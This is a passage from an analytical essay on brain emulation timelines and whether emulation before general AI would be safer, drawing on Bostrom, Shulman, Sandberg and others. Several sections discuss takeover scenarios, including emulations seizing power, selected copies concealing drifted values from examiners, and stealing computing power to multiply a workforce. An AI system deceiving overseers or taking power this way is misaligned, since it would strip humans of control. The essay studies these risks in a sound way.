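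These dates leave out the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. In 20% of the original runs, computers never became powerful enough, and that share rose to 51% when the model used the other price record. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combined his own guesses. The model also set no limit on the scanning budget, which looks like a serious omission now that estimates for mapping a human brain reach $100 billion.

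Sandberg's model is now mainly of historical interest. In more than half of its scenarios, computing was the last requirement to be met. By contrast, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

Schons based newer estimates on technological trends and conversations with dozens of experts.

| First convincing emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | How far off it could be |
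|---|---|---|---|
| Animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years and ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years and ten times the cost |

Each step depends on the success of the previous one. With the full allowance for error, a human emulation could arrive as late as the 2090s. The budget also assumes that mapping gets considerably cheaper, since Schons's estimate for the first human wiring map alone is about $100 billion at current equipment costs.

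The late-2040s date relies even more on finding a way around the shortage of recordings. Measuring every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second. The largest recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues describe cover about a million neurons twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would be enough for a mouse in about 55 years and for a human in about a century.

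The trend may well stop sooner because light can travel only so far through tissue. Schons hopes instead that researchers will learn to infer neurons' activity from structural and molecular data, which they can collect from dead brains. The essay describes this approach as speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Cheaper microscopes will not be enough without it, so the forecast for humans will become much more credible if the approach works on flies and fish.

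### AI in December 2026

Other forms of AI are much further ahead. In December 2026, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that one of Anthropic's models had settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old mathematical question, and that computer proof checkers had accepted the result. AI also does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration*, published in November, that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

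These systems are still much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Whether such systems already count as general AI depends on the standard used.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but even several years late, the system would arrive close to the first fruit fly emulation on Schons's schedule and long before the first human one. The memo on emulation and the AI transition predicts general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It is right that the predicted dates for emulation and general AI barely overlap, though it exaggerates in claiming that everyone who has thought about the question believes emulation will not come first.

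Money widens the gap. The memo estimates that projects specifically aimed at brain emulation receive tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Better AI will help emulation researchers too, but Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process equally, since technicians still have to prepare tissue, run microscopes and keep animals alive. (How quickly a much more advanced AI could finish the work is the subject of a later section.)

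### Which orders are still plausible?

By far the most likely order is now de novo AI first and brain emulation later, if emulation happens at all. Brain-derived AI could still arrive before emulation, as Bostrom expected, but other powerful AI would probably already exist by then. To become the first general AI, it would have to overtake language models within a few years. Flourish's schedule of seven to ten years is probably too slow.

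In one possible order, narrow AI makes brain emulation possible and other general AI comes last. This has already begun, in the sense that researchers use AI to map brains. It could be completed only if AI stopped improving when it could trace neurons but not do most human work. That looks unlikely, because the leading models have already gone well beyond neuron-tracing tools.

For emulation to come first, general AI would have to take at least another 20 years by Schons's optimistic estimate, or almost 40 by Sandberg's median estimate. That could happen if researchers ran into an unexpected technical barrier, or if governments agreed to stop developing more capable AI systems and enforced the agreement for decades. The agreement would have to allow the AI tools used in brain mapping, because banning them would delay emulation too.

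Funding for emulation would also have to rise from tens of millions of dollars a year to billions, early enough for researchers to emulate a fly and a mouse before attempting a human. They would have to show that they could predict how neurons behave without recording every one. A sudden breakthrough in scanning would help, but a good scan is of little use without a model that can simulate the brain from it.

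Even if human brain emulation succeeds on this schedule, it might not produce general AI. Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, not a copy of one person. The essay lists plasticity among the necessary components, but on the memo's interpretation, the forecast describes a brain whose long-term connections stay fixed. Such a model could not learn a job, so an emulation that could do most human work would probably arrive later than these forecasts suggest.

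## Would the world be safer if brain emulation came before general AI?

Most participants in the 2009 poll that Salamon reported expected brain emulation to be the safer route to general AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that emulated researchers would probably make the later development of other AI less dangerous, but that emulations would bring their own dangers. He found it very unclear whether the combined risk from emulations and later AI would be smaller than the risk of building AI without emulations. Eth, writing three years later, thought that emulation first would probably be safer. Nobody had an emulation to study, so both sides argued from what they knew about people, computers and economics. Emulation now looks unlikely to come first, but these arguments would matter again if governments halted AI development for decades.

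### Bostrom's three possible advantages

Bostrom has doubts about three reasons why emulations might be safer than AI built from scratch: people would understand them better, they would inherit human motives, and they might lead to a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise of machine intelligence from roughly human level to far above it.

One argument for developing brain emulation first is that we would understand emulations better than other AI, because we have a lot of experience with human minds. Salamon suggests using psychology to select people for scanning, and designing institutions in advance so that emulations have good reasons to behave well. Eth expects psychologists and psychiatrists to be able to screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, which would be much harder with an unfamiliar kind of AI.

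Bostrom replies that this experience covers people as they are now, and emulations may soon be different because their owners will want to improve them. Knowing what a digitised engineer can do doesn't tell us how she will react to a change that doubles her working memory. Programmers might be able to design an AI whose behaviour they could predict both now and after an upgrade. Bostrom therefore accepts that an emulation might be more predictable than a typical AI, but not that it would be more predictable than one built by competent, safety-conscious programmers.

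This reply has weakened since 2014. Developers train today's leading AI systems on enormous amounts of data instead of designing their reasoning step by step, and often can't explain how a system reaches an answer. Realistically, we would be comparing a mind we partly understand from long experience with a program that its makers partly understand.

The claim that emulations would inherit human motives is more important, and people have disagreed about it for longer. In the mailing-list discussion *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) defended the view that humanity was more likely to survive a transition driven by uploading than one driven by AI. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had concluded the opposite, arguing that designers could potentially control an AI's motives but would have no control over those of an unmodified upload. Sandberg answered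 that only some motives are safe and that an AI is unlikely to get one of them by chance, so much depends on what its designers can predict.

Bostrom replies that an emulation might not inherit its template's motives, because capturing them could require a very accurate copy. *Superintelligence 27* adds that an emulation may need less accuracy to do a useful job than to inherit those motives. An owner might then have a productive worker with a damaged conscience. Some people with injuries to the lower part of the frontal lobes keep a normal IQ but become reckless or callous, which gives some reason to worry about this.

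Eth is more hopeful, arguing that brains tolerate small disturbances and an emulation might similarly tolerate small mistakes. That may be true of random errors scattered through the brain, but it's less reassuring for a systematic error, such as a wrong rule for how one chemical affects every synapse that responds to it.

Even a perfect copy of a brain would be only as trustworthy as a person. Bostrom points out that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that it may be hard to predict how even a virtuous person would act after being moved into a strange environment, made far more intelligent and offered a chance to dominate the world. A member of the online reading group for Bostrom's book suggested emulating elephants instead, since they don't hunt or make war, but another member replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

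Still, an emulation would probably have recognisably human motives, whereas an AI might have no goal except something like calculating the digits of pi. This is reassuring only to the extent that human motives can be trusted.

The third supposed advantage, a slower takeoff, has the least support. Bostrom suggests two reasons it might be true. An emulation probably needs more computing power than an efficient AI of the same ability, so fewer copies could run on the computers available when the technology arrived. (The next section covers this hardware overhang.) Also, an AI might use all the available computers to form one enormously intelligent mind, while emulations might gain only in speed and numbers. Eth adds that the brain's messy design would make it hard to improve quickly, and that the world already has seven billion human-level minds, none of which has taken it over.

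The last comparison is not very convincing, because emulations could be copied quickly in large numbers and humans cannot. *Superintelligence 27* calls it unclear whether the transition would be slower, and gives an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. An emulation missing one essential component might be useless, and adding that component could quickly turn it into a skilled worker whom anyone with the file could copy. According to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010), standard economic models suggest that cheap emulations could double the size of the economy every few weeks or less. This might be slower than the fastest AI takeoff that people imagine, but it would still leave governments very little time to pass laws.

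One drawback of a slower takeoff is that it gives several companies or countries time to become powerful, so that no single one can impose safety rules on the others. Bostrom is very doubtful that this outcome would be desirable.

### Why brain-derived AI comes last in the ranking

Bostrom considers brain-derived AI the least safe of the three routes on average, although he accepts that some AIs designed from scratch would be less safe than some brain-derived ones. The table gives his reasons.

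| Route | Do its builders need to understand how it thinks? | Would it have human motives? |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Usually, if they build it from the ground up | Only if somebody succeeds in putting them in |
| Brain-derived AI | Not necessarily, because they can copy parts that they don't understand | Not by default |
| Brain emulation | Mainly at the level of its components | Yes, if the copy is accurate enough |

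Brain-derived AI does badly on both counts, because its builders might assemble pieces of biology without knowing why they work, as emulators might, and the result would not be a particular person. If Byrnes is right that the brain's learning systems are largely separate from the circuits behind its basic drives, it would be natural for a company to copy the learning systems and leave out the drives, since it would want an AI that learned like a person but didn't get hungry, jealous or bored. That might also leave out the basis of compassion.

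Eth presents the same ranking as a J-shaped curve. The horizontal axis is an AI's similarity to a human brain, and the vertical axis is its expected safety. The curve falls at first because more brain-like designs are messier, which makes it harder to give them whatever values their builders choose. It rises steeply close to a complete human brain, because the system begins to contain human values of its own. De novo AI is at the left end, brain-derived AI is near the bottom, and accurate emulation is at the top right.

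The curve summarizes an argument rather than measurements. If safety rises steeply only at the end, a copy that is 95% right could be much less safe than a perfect one, and might belong near the bottom of the curve with brain-derived AI. Eth believes that the brain tolerates small errors, which implies that the curve is fairly flat at the top. Nobody knows which is true, and the answer would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to switch on an early emulation.

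The left end of the curve is probably lower than it appeared in 2014 or 2017. Today's AI developers often don't understand the systems they build, whereas Bostrom assumed that people who build something from the ground up usually have to understand it. De novo AI therefore now shares one of the two faults that made brain-derived AI look so dangerous, though this doesn't make brain-derived AI any safer.

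### How a short lead could become thousands of years

Salamon and Shulman did not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design general AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. Salamon describes both the present world and a world with emulations as unstable, and lists four stable states that might follow: extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. Developing emulation first would be worthwhile if it made a controlled explosion more likely.

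Their main reason for thinking that it might is that emulations could run faster than people. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before any other country. Suppose that a project has a similar lead in brain emulation and enough computers to run its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed. The time they experience before a competitor catches up is

lead time × speed = 4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years.

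In Bostrom's more extreme example, a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed provides 50,000 years of thinking time. (A section below considers how fast emulations could realistically run.) Many copies could also work on different parts of the problem at once. If the leaders used their advantage to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, they could take as long as they liked.

Emulated researchers would think faster, but the computers on which they tested their AI programs would not speed up to match. At 1,000 times human speed, a test that took a day would seem to take almost three years. If making AI safe depends mostly on careful reasoning, 4,000 years of thinking should help enormously. If it depends on training large systems and seeing what goes wrong, the researchers would spend much of that time waiting.

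Salamon sees a safety advantage in developing brain emulation first. Emulated researchers could do more thinking for each computation they ran, so they would have more reason to work out a theory of safe AI and less reason to try enormous numbers of designs by brute force. They would also find AI easier to supervise, because fast emulations would see a program run in slow motion, and many copies could check different parts of its behaviour.

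In the talk, Salamon borrows a joke from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Salamon and Shulman worked. The joke, called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. For ordinary people, better computers make dangerous AI easier to build each year. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so to them the computers would not seem to improve.

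Eth suggests that fast emulations could also help teach an AI human values. One way to do this is to have people judge the AI's behaviour and train it on their judgements, but people are slow. An emulated judge running at 1,000 times human speed could provide as much feedback in a day as a person could in almost three years. Emulations might also be able to keep up with an AI connected directly to their simulated brains, so that they could continue to direct the combined system.

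These plans assume that the people who get emulation first will care about safety. Eth thinks this is fairly likely, because most people would want to upload someone more ethical than themselves when the technology is new and the stakes are obvious. But a company might choose its most productive employee, or a government might choose its most obedient official.

### Would rival AI builders get the same extra time?

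One objection is that emulation would speed up work on unsafe AI as well as safe AI. Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, two regular contributors to the forum LessWrong, argued about this in a discussion called *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. Nesov accepted that emulation might allow thousands of subjective years of work on safe AI, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years without it. But he argued that people building unsafe AI would also get thousands of years, and would still tend to finish first because unsafe AI is easier to build. Safety researchers would benefit only if they gained control of most of the emulations, which Nesov thought no more likely than solving the safety problem beforehand.

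Dai replied that a race to emulate brains would be fairer than a direct race to build AI. The careful side has the harder task in building AI, so it needs a big advantage in people or computers. Both sides have the same task in emulating brains, and the careful side may need to win by only a small margin.

A simple model shows how much depends on the margin. Suppose that safe AI takes S years of research at human speed and unsafe AI takes U years. A careful group gets emulations L calendar years before a reckless group of the same size, and both then run them at k times human speed. If neither group has made a start on AI, the careful group finishes first when

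L > (S − U) / k.

If S is 300 years and U is 100 (both invented numbers), the careful group would need a head start of more than 200 years at human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, it would need only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Dai's argument relies on this reduction. But if both groups get emulations on the same day, L is zero and the careful group loses at any speed, as Nesov feared. If the reckless group gets them first, the speed-up only makes the catastrophe happen sooner.

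So the argument for gaining time requires a clear leader as well as fast emulations. A group with a four-year lead in neuroscience might keep only a few days of it if a competitor stole its files, since the finished emulations would run on anybody's computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that developing emulation openly would probably be safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour openness. Open research would help outsiders check the technology, but it would also tend to shorten the lead on which Salamon's argument depends.

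Dai also argued that a group in full control of emulation would have no pressing need for other kinds of AI. It would already have as much intelligent labour as it could run, and could take its time deciding what to do next. Nesov replied that the group would have "No strong reason but natural stupidity" to hurry. Nesov therefore wanted researchers to develop the theory of safe AI in advance, so that a decision to wait would seem respectable.

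Nesov also thought the value of early safety work depended on how hard AI was to build. If AI was easy to build, it would probably arrive before emulation and nobody would get the extra years. If it was very hard, the world would reach the emulation race anyway. Progress since then suggests that the first case was the one to prepare for.

### Dangers from the emulations themselves

People can benefit from emulated researchers in the second transition only if they survive the first. The first emulations may not be as calm and public-spirited as these arguments require. In the 2012 paper on untrustworthy emulations, Shulman observes that it would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the human population. But researchers will probably improve emulation gradually, and a company may be able to sell a distorted mind before anyone can make a sound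 one.

Selection could begin when a project chooses whom to scan. Scanning destroys the brain, so a project that scans living volunteers would attract people who are unusually willing to take risks, which is a bad trait in anyone handling dangerous technology. Scanning people who had already died would avoid this problem, but there would be fewer candidates.

Self-modification is a more serious danger. Salamon describes the brain as "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. This might slow deliberate improvement. But evolution improved the brain without understanding it, and emulators could use a similar method. They could make a thousand copies of an emulation, change each one slightly, test them all, keep the best and repeat the process. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill. An operator willing to delete the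 failures could still make progress.

This method is risky because intelligence is easier to test than character. A copy can show that it has become better at mathematics by solving harder problems, but it's much more difficult to show that it still cares about other people, especially if it has become clever enough to know what the examiners want to hear. After many rounds of selection, an upload whose values the original person would have found repugnant could set off an intelligence explosion.

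Eth expects emulations to be careful about enhancements that might change their values, because people don't usually want to turn into someone whose aims they reject. To help them, Bostrom proposes that a project give each enhancement to a few emulations first and have a panel of their unenhanced colleagues study the effects. Others would receive the enhancement only if the panel was satisfied. Emulations whose values had changed for the worse would get no further upgrades and no part in important decisions. The procedure is sensible but slow, and a project in a close race might skip it.

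Moral objections to experimenting on emulations could make the world less safe. Such experiments would raise many of the same problems as experiments on people, and consent would not settle all of them. Bostrom worries that conscientious teams might hold back from studying how to adjust an emulation's motives while continuing to make it more capable. Less scrupulous teams could also take the lead. On the other hand, people would probably recognise that an emulated human could suffer, and might fail to notice suffering in a less familiar kind of AI.

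### Competition among copies

Shulman argues in the 2010 paper that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. An owner could save an emulation when it was most alert and best informed, then start a copy from that saved state for each short job and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might increase output several-fold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

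Most people would presumably object to being deleted in the evening, even if an identical copy started work the next morning, but a superorganism needs only a few who don't, because it can copy them. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

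A small difference in productivity could determine which emulations survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary emulation earns $10 an hour and its computer costs $9 an hour. While copies are profitable, owners will make more of them, bidding up the price of computers until it reaches $10. A lineage that earns $10.50 can pay $10.20, and at that price ordinary emulations no longer earn enough to cover the cost of their computers. In an unregulated market, Shulman expects superorganisms to make up most of the emulated population.

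Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had described this danger more generally. Evolution doesn't necessarily lead to better lives, and competition might gradually replace the kinds of beings we care about with complex and intelligent organisations. A worker who never jokes, makes friends or listens to music might be slightly cheaper to run, and if each owner chose the cheaper worker, this future could come about without anyone choosing it.

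Eth's hope that people would upload the unusually ethical applies to the technology's early days. In the mature economy that Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers would choose emulations by how profitable they were. Hanson predicts that most of them would be smarter, more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than people today, all of which would help with AI safety. But they would live in a much more competitive world, where a firm might regard safety precautions as a luxury.

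### Concentrated power

The loyalty of copies to each other could be dangerous even without a market. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders. With emulations, a ruler could staff the whole state with copies of one saved mind that had passed every test of loyalty. Shulman notes that the ruler could reset each copy to the saved version after a short period of work, before it developed doubts. The ruler could also assign a copy to watch each of the other residents.

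Such a state might also be more willing to go to war. In Shulman's example, a country could destroy its enemy with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism might accept it, since it could restore its members from files and run them on captured computers.

However, the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a treaty. Two countries that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side to look for forbidden AI projects. After an inspection, the teams would return to an earlier saved state and forget any secrets unrelated to the treaty, so each country could admit them without giving away its military plans. Shulman therefore concludes that superorganisms would increase the risk of permanent rule by a power with bad values, but reduce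 the risk of competition that nobody could stop.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for the Singularity Institute's view that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. Shulman's argument makes this easier to imagine, but several rival superorganisms could also coexist, at least for a time. Its weakest assumption is that owners would be free to create and delete human minds on a vast scale. A government that treated deletion as killing could remove much of the superorganisms' advantage within its borders, but it might not be able to keep such a law if its neighbours' economies were doubling every month.

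### Adding up the two transitions

Bostrom doubts that developing emulation first would be safer, mainly because de novo AI could still follow. A mature AI would not have to keep the brain's design, so it would probably become more powerful than any emulation. Humanity would therefore have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to AI. If AI came first, there would be only one, because a mature AI would make any later emulation much less important.

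Some invented numbers show how the risks combine. Suppose that the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparable and permanent loss, is 0.50 if general AI comes first. If emulation comes first, it carries a risk of 0.15. Provided that humanity survives, the help of emulations reduces the later risk from AI to 0.35. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.85 × 0.65, so the total risk is

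1 − 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.45.

This is slightly better than 0.50. But if emulations reduce the later risk only to 0.45, the total becomes

1 − 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.53,

and AI first would have been safer, even though the emulations did make AI less dangerous.

More generally, let A be the risk if AI comes first, E the risk from emulation and Q the risk from AI after emulation. The emulation-first ordering is safer when

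Q < (A − E) / (1 − E).

The table gives the result for several invented values.

| Risk if AI comes first (A) | Risk from emulation (E) | Later AI risk (Q) must be below | Reduction that emulations must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 43% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 71% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | Impossible | Impossible |

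The answer depends first on how dangerous AI would be without emulations. If catastrophe is 90% likely, emulated researchers need to reduce the risk only slightly to justify developing emulation first. If it's 10% likely, adding a 15% risk to reduce it makes no sense, however brilliant the emulations are. Bostrom reached the same conclusion without numbers, writing that the emulation-first path should attract only those who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI.

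Eth is pessimistic in this sense, expecting it to be extremely hard to specify values such as fairness and happiness for an AI. Eth also thinks that emulation would be relatively safe and that most of the danger would lie in the second transition. These views imply a high A and a low E, which favours emulation. Someone who takes Shulman's totalitarian superorganisms seriously would choose a higher E. The disagreement is therefore partly about computer science and partly about whether powerful humans, or copies of them, are more frightening than powerful machines.

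Q depends on what the emulations do. A careful group with a secure lead and thousands of subjective years might reduce Q a great deal, but many emulations working for competing firms might increase it by building AI sooner and under more pressure. Bostrom also suggests that emulations would be better able than people to control a new AI, because they would be closer to it in speed and ability. But he does not give this much weight, because a mature AI might still be far ahead of them.

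The calculation also assumes that an attempt at emulation succeeds. Suppose that it produces brain-derived AI instead with probability p, and that this carries a risk of 0.60, which is again an invented number. With the more favourable total of 0.45 for successful emulation, the overall risk is

0.60p + 0.45(1 − p).

This is above 0.50 if p is more than about one in three. A person could believe, without contradiction, that the world would be safer if emulation came first and that trying to bring this about would be a mistake.

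A single probability of catastrophe also combines outcomes that differ in how bad they are. An upload whose values had drifted might create a world much worse than it could have been but better than extinction. That world might also be worse than extinction, since humans have motives for cruelty that an indifferent AI would lack. People who disagree about how bad these outcomes are may disagree about which technology should come first, even if they accept the same probabilities.

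Progress in AI has changed the comparison as well. Bostrom and Eth imagined emulations arriving before anyone knew how to build general AI. If a long ban on AI development let emulation come first now, the designs for powerful AI would survive the ban, so a reckless group with emulations might need very little research to build general AI. In the model above, U would be close to zero, and the careful group would need a longer lead or faster emulations. However, a world that could enforce such a ban would already have solved much of the coordination problem that makes AI dangerous, so people would have less need of emulations for protection and more time to decide whether they wanted them.

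## Does it matter whether scanning, computing power or brain models come last?

Brain emulation needs a detailed scan, a model that can turn the scan into a working brain, and a computer powerful enough to run it. Emulation becomes possible only when the last of the three is ready, and the other two may have been improving for decades by then.

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom points out that the order affects how much warning people get. It also affects how many emulations can run at the start. If computers are already far more powerful than an emulation needs, the first successful emulation could be copied into an enormous workforce almost at once. This is a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up before the software that can use it exists.

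| Last to mature | Warning | Emulations at the start | People available to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Long | Few, slow and expensive | Many, if scans are in storage |
| Scanning | Fairly long | Possibly very many | Few |
| Brain model | Possibly very little | Possibly very many | Many, if scans are in storage |

### Computing power last

Suppose researchers have a good scan and a model they trust, but their best computer runs it at a hundredth of normal speed. The emulation would take more than three months to experience a day. It would be a major scientific achievement but far too slow to be useful as a worker. Better computers would gradually make it useful, and everyone could foresee this.

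If computing power comes last, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals would show that the method worked while human brains were still too large to emulate. His 2014 computer model calculates how many emulations $1 million could run when the technology arrives, since at about that price an emulation begins to compete with human workers. When computing comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the projects in the model spend between $1 million and $1 billion to run their first emulation. Energy could also hold back growth, since some of the early emulations in the model use more electricity than the world now generates.

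Hanson made a similar economic argument in 2008. An emulation that costs more than any human worker has little direct value, and companies would start selling emulated labour only when it became clearly cheaper than people in some profession. Highly paid specialists would presumably face competition well before other workers.

But Hanson also expected developers to look for biological details they could leave out of the first emulations, and he thought this would easily cut the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold cut would have the same effect as many years of progress in hardware, and might take much less time. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut so much without understanding the brain well enough to write an AI from scratch. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives Hanson some support, since it suggests that early emulations may need more detail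 than later ones. The change would therefore be gradual only if the first emulations did not use far more computing power than necessary.

### Scanning last

Progress in scanning is easy to follow. Anyone can check what volume of brain tissue laboratories map each year and what it costs, and compare the volume with that of a human brain. A project to scan a whole human brain would probably need thousands of microscopes, which would be hard to hide. Sandberg treats scanning as basically an engineering problem.

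This warning would not prevent an overhang, because computers could keep improving while the microscopes ran. Sandberg is particularly concerned that a few scanned brains might become the templates for a great many emulations. If the first scan costs $100 billion, its owners will probably make a million copies of one person before they scan a million people. Any fault in that person's character, or in the scan, would then affect the whole workforce. The copies might also find it unusually easy to conspire, as in Shulman's superorganisms.

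### The brain model last

Change could be most abrupt if laboratories had stored good scans and computers were cheap, but nobody could yet make a scan behave like a person. Sandberg warns that a breakthrough might then come after a long period of apparent failure, when most people had stopped paying attention to the field.

A comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* explains how steady research could have sudden results. Most technologies improve fairly smoothly because people design them bit by bit, whereas people building brain emulations would be "stealing" a design that already exists. The comment compares this to trying to steal nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Our lock-picking tools might improve for years without giving us any nanotechnology, and then one more small improvement would give us all of it. The analogy is a little too neat, since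 a partly correct brain model might still be useful.

The size of the overhang depends on how long the model takes. Suppose that one emulation becomes affordable at some date, and that the cost of running it then halves every h years. If the model arrives t years after that date, the same money will run

N = 2^(t/h)

copies. With a halving time of two years and a delay of 20 years, there are ten halvings, and N is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A project that could have afforded one emulated engineer can start with about a thousand. It could also run fewer of them at higher speed, as far as the hardware allowed.

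| Time for the cost to halve | Copies after a 10-year delay | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 3 years | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |
| 5 years | 4 | 16 | 64 |

Sandberg's model produces some much larger overhangs. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, $1 million most often pays for fewer than a thousand emulations, but in about a quarter of these scenarios it pays for several billion or more. The most extreme results occur when the brain is surprisingly simple and the breakthrough comes very late, and Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them.

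A large overhang would give owners a strong reason to make copies quickly. Shulman argues that they would continue until rising computer rents eliminated the profit. The world's stock of computers would then limit the number of emulations, and that stock would be very large if the brain model had come last.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, describes the same effect for AI in general, based on a talk he gave with Shulman. If hardware is the main obstacle, the first human-level AI will probably use about as much computing power as its makers can afford, so the number of such AIs can grow only as fast as computers improve. If good ideas are the main obstacle, computers will keep improving while researchers look for them. Adding researchers may not help much, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could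 match 1,000 people working for ten. He concludes that AI would tend to arrive gradually if it comes early and suddenly if it comes late, and that the same applies to brain emulation if progress in neuroscience stalls.

This also gave Sandberg an unusual view of spillover from emulation research to AI. If AI was held back by missing insights, and emulation research supplied them, AI would arrive earlier and on weaker computers. He thought this would be relatively good, because people would have more time to make it safe. Critics of emulation research usually regard any speeding up of AI as a drawback. They disagree with Sandberg about whether extra years before AI arrives are worth more than a slower change afterwards.

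### Could a thousandfold overhang start an explosion?

Emulated researchers could work on making emulations cheaper, which would allow still more of them to run. In 2008 Shulman described this feedback with a simple equation. Let s be the total research done so far on emulation design, measured in researcher-years, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

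ds/dt = h × e(s).

Research accumulates at a rate equal to the number of researchers, and their discoveries raise e. The more hardware there is, the more researchers a given discovery adds. With little hardware, diminishing returns may cancel the gain.

Suppose for simplicity that e rises in proportion to s. The research total then doubles at regular intervals, whose length is inversely proportional to h. If a project with just enough hardware took a year for each doubling, one with a thousand times as much would take about nine hours. No real project could keep up this pace for long, since experiments take time and the easy improvements would run out. But the overhang would matter most in the first weeks, when governments would have had the least time to react.

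Hanson was not convinced that this would let one project take over the world, because information leaks, competitors could also invest, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that the leader would have a cheaper supply of excellent engineers than anyone else and could use them to stay ahead. Who is right depends partly on the overhang. A one-year lead may not matter if emulations are slow and expensive, but with a thousandfold overhang the leader might finish most of the available improvements before anyone else had a working emulation.

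### Is it safer to emulate brains early?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether brain emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and how policy could address them. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order of the research leading up to it. They think emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This follows from the reasoning about overhangs, since society can adapt as the number of emulations grows if computing is still barely adequate when the model works.

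They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would mean more emulations at the start. This would presumably help by adding variety, since scans of thousands of people would make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. But that depends on whose brains are scanned and who controls the scans. A government that had scanned only its own loyal officials would start with many emulations but little variety.

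These two recommendations could conflict. Early scanning makes it more likely that the brain model will come last, and a late model is the usual cause of a sudden change. The only order that clearly satisfies both is scanning first, models next and computing power last. Many scans would be ready when the model worked, but slow computers would still limit how many emulations could run. A funder wanting this order would have to pay for neuroscience as well as scanning, or the scans would go unused while computers got cheaper.

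Computer security matters too. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can stop others from using their computers without permission. If processor time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between countries more. An honest company has to buy or rent a computer for each copy, but an attacker who can break into data centres could multiply a loyal workforce without paying for computers. Cheap, plentiful and badly protected computers would be an overhang that the first group to emulate a skilled hacker might seize. Eckersley and Sandberg's qualified support for open research, discussed in the previous section, depends on solving this problem.

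### A library of stored connectomes

Steven Byrnes considers the possibility that complete human connectomes are already in storage when researchers discover the brain's learning algorithms. He expects builders of brain-derived AI to use such a discovery before emulators can. But if emulation mainly lacked an understanding of how the brain works, the same discovery would also let researchers run the stored brains, and emulation might nearly tie with brain-derived AI. With luck and very good secrecy, Byrnes thinks, emulations might even exist for a few years before other brain-like AI does.

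Whether it would be close depends on how much work remains after the discovery. The obstacles that Byrnes lists for emulation in general, such as translating a person's memories for a computer and adapting the copy to a new body, could still take years to overcome. Byrnes notes, however, that people adapt to severe changes such as quadriplegia. If the stored connectomes lacked essential information, emulation developers might have to start again with new volunteers, while AI developers could use the algorithms immediately.

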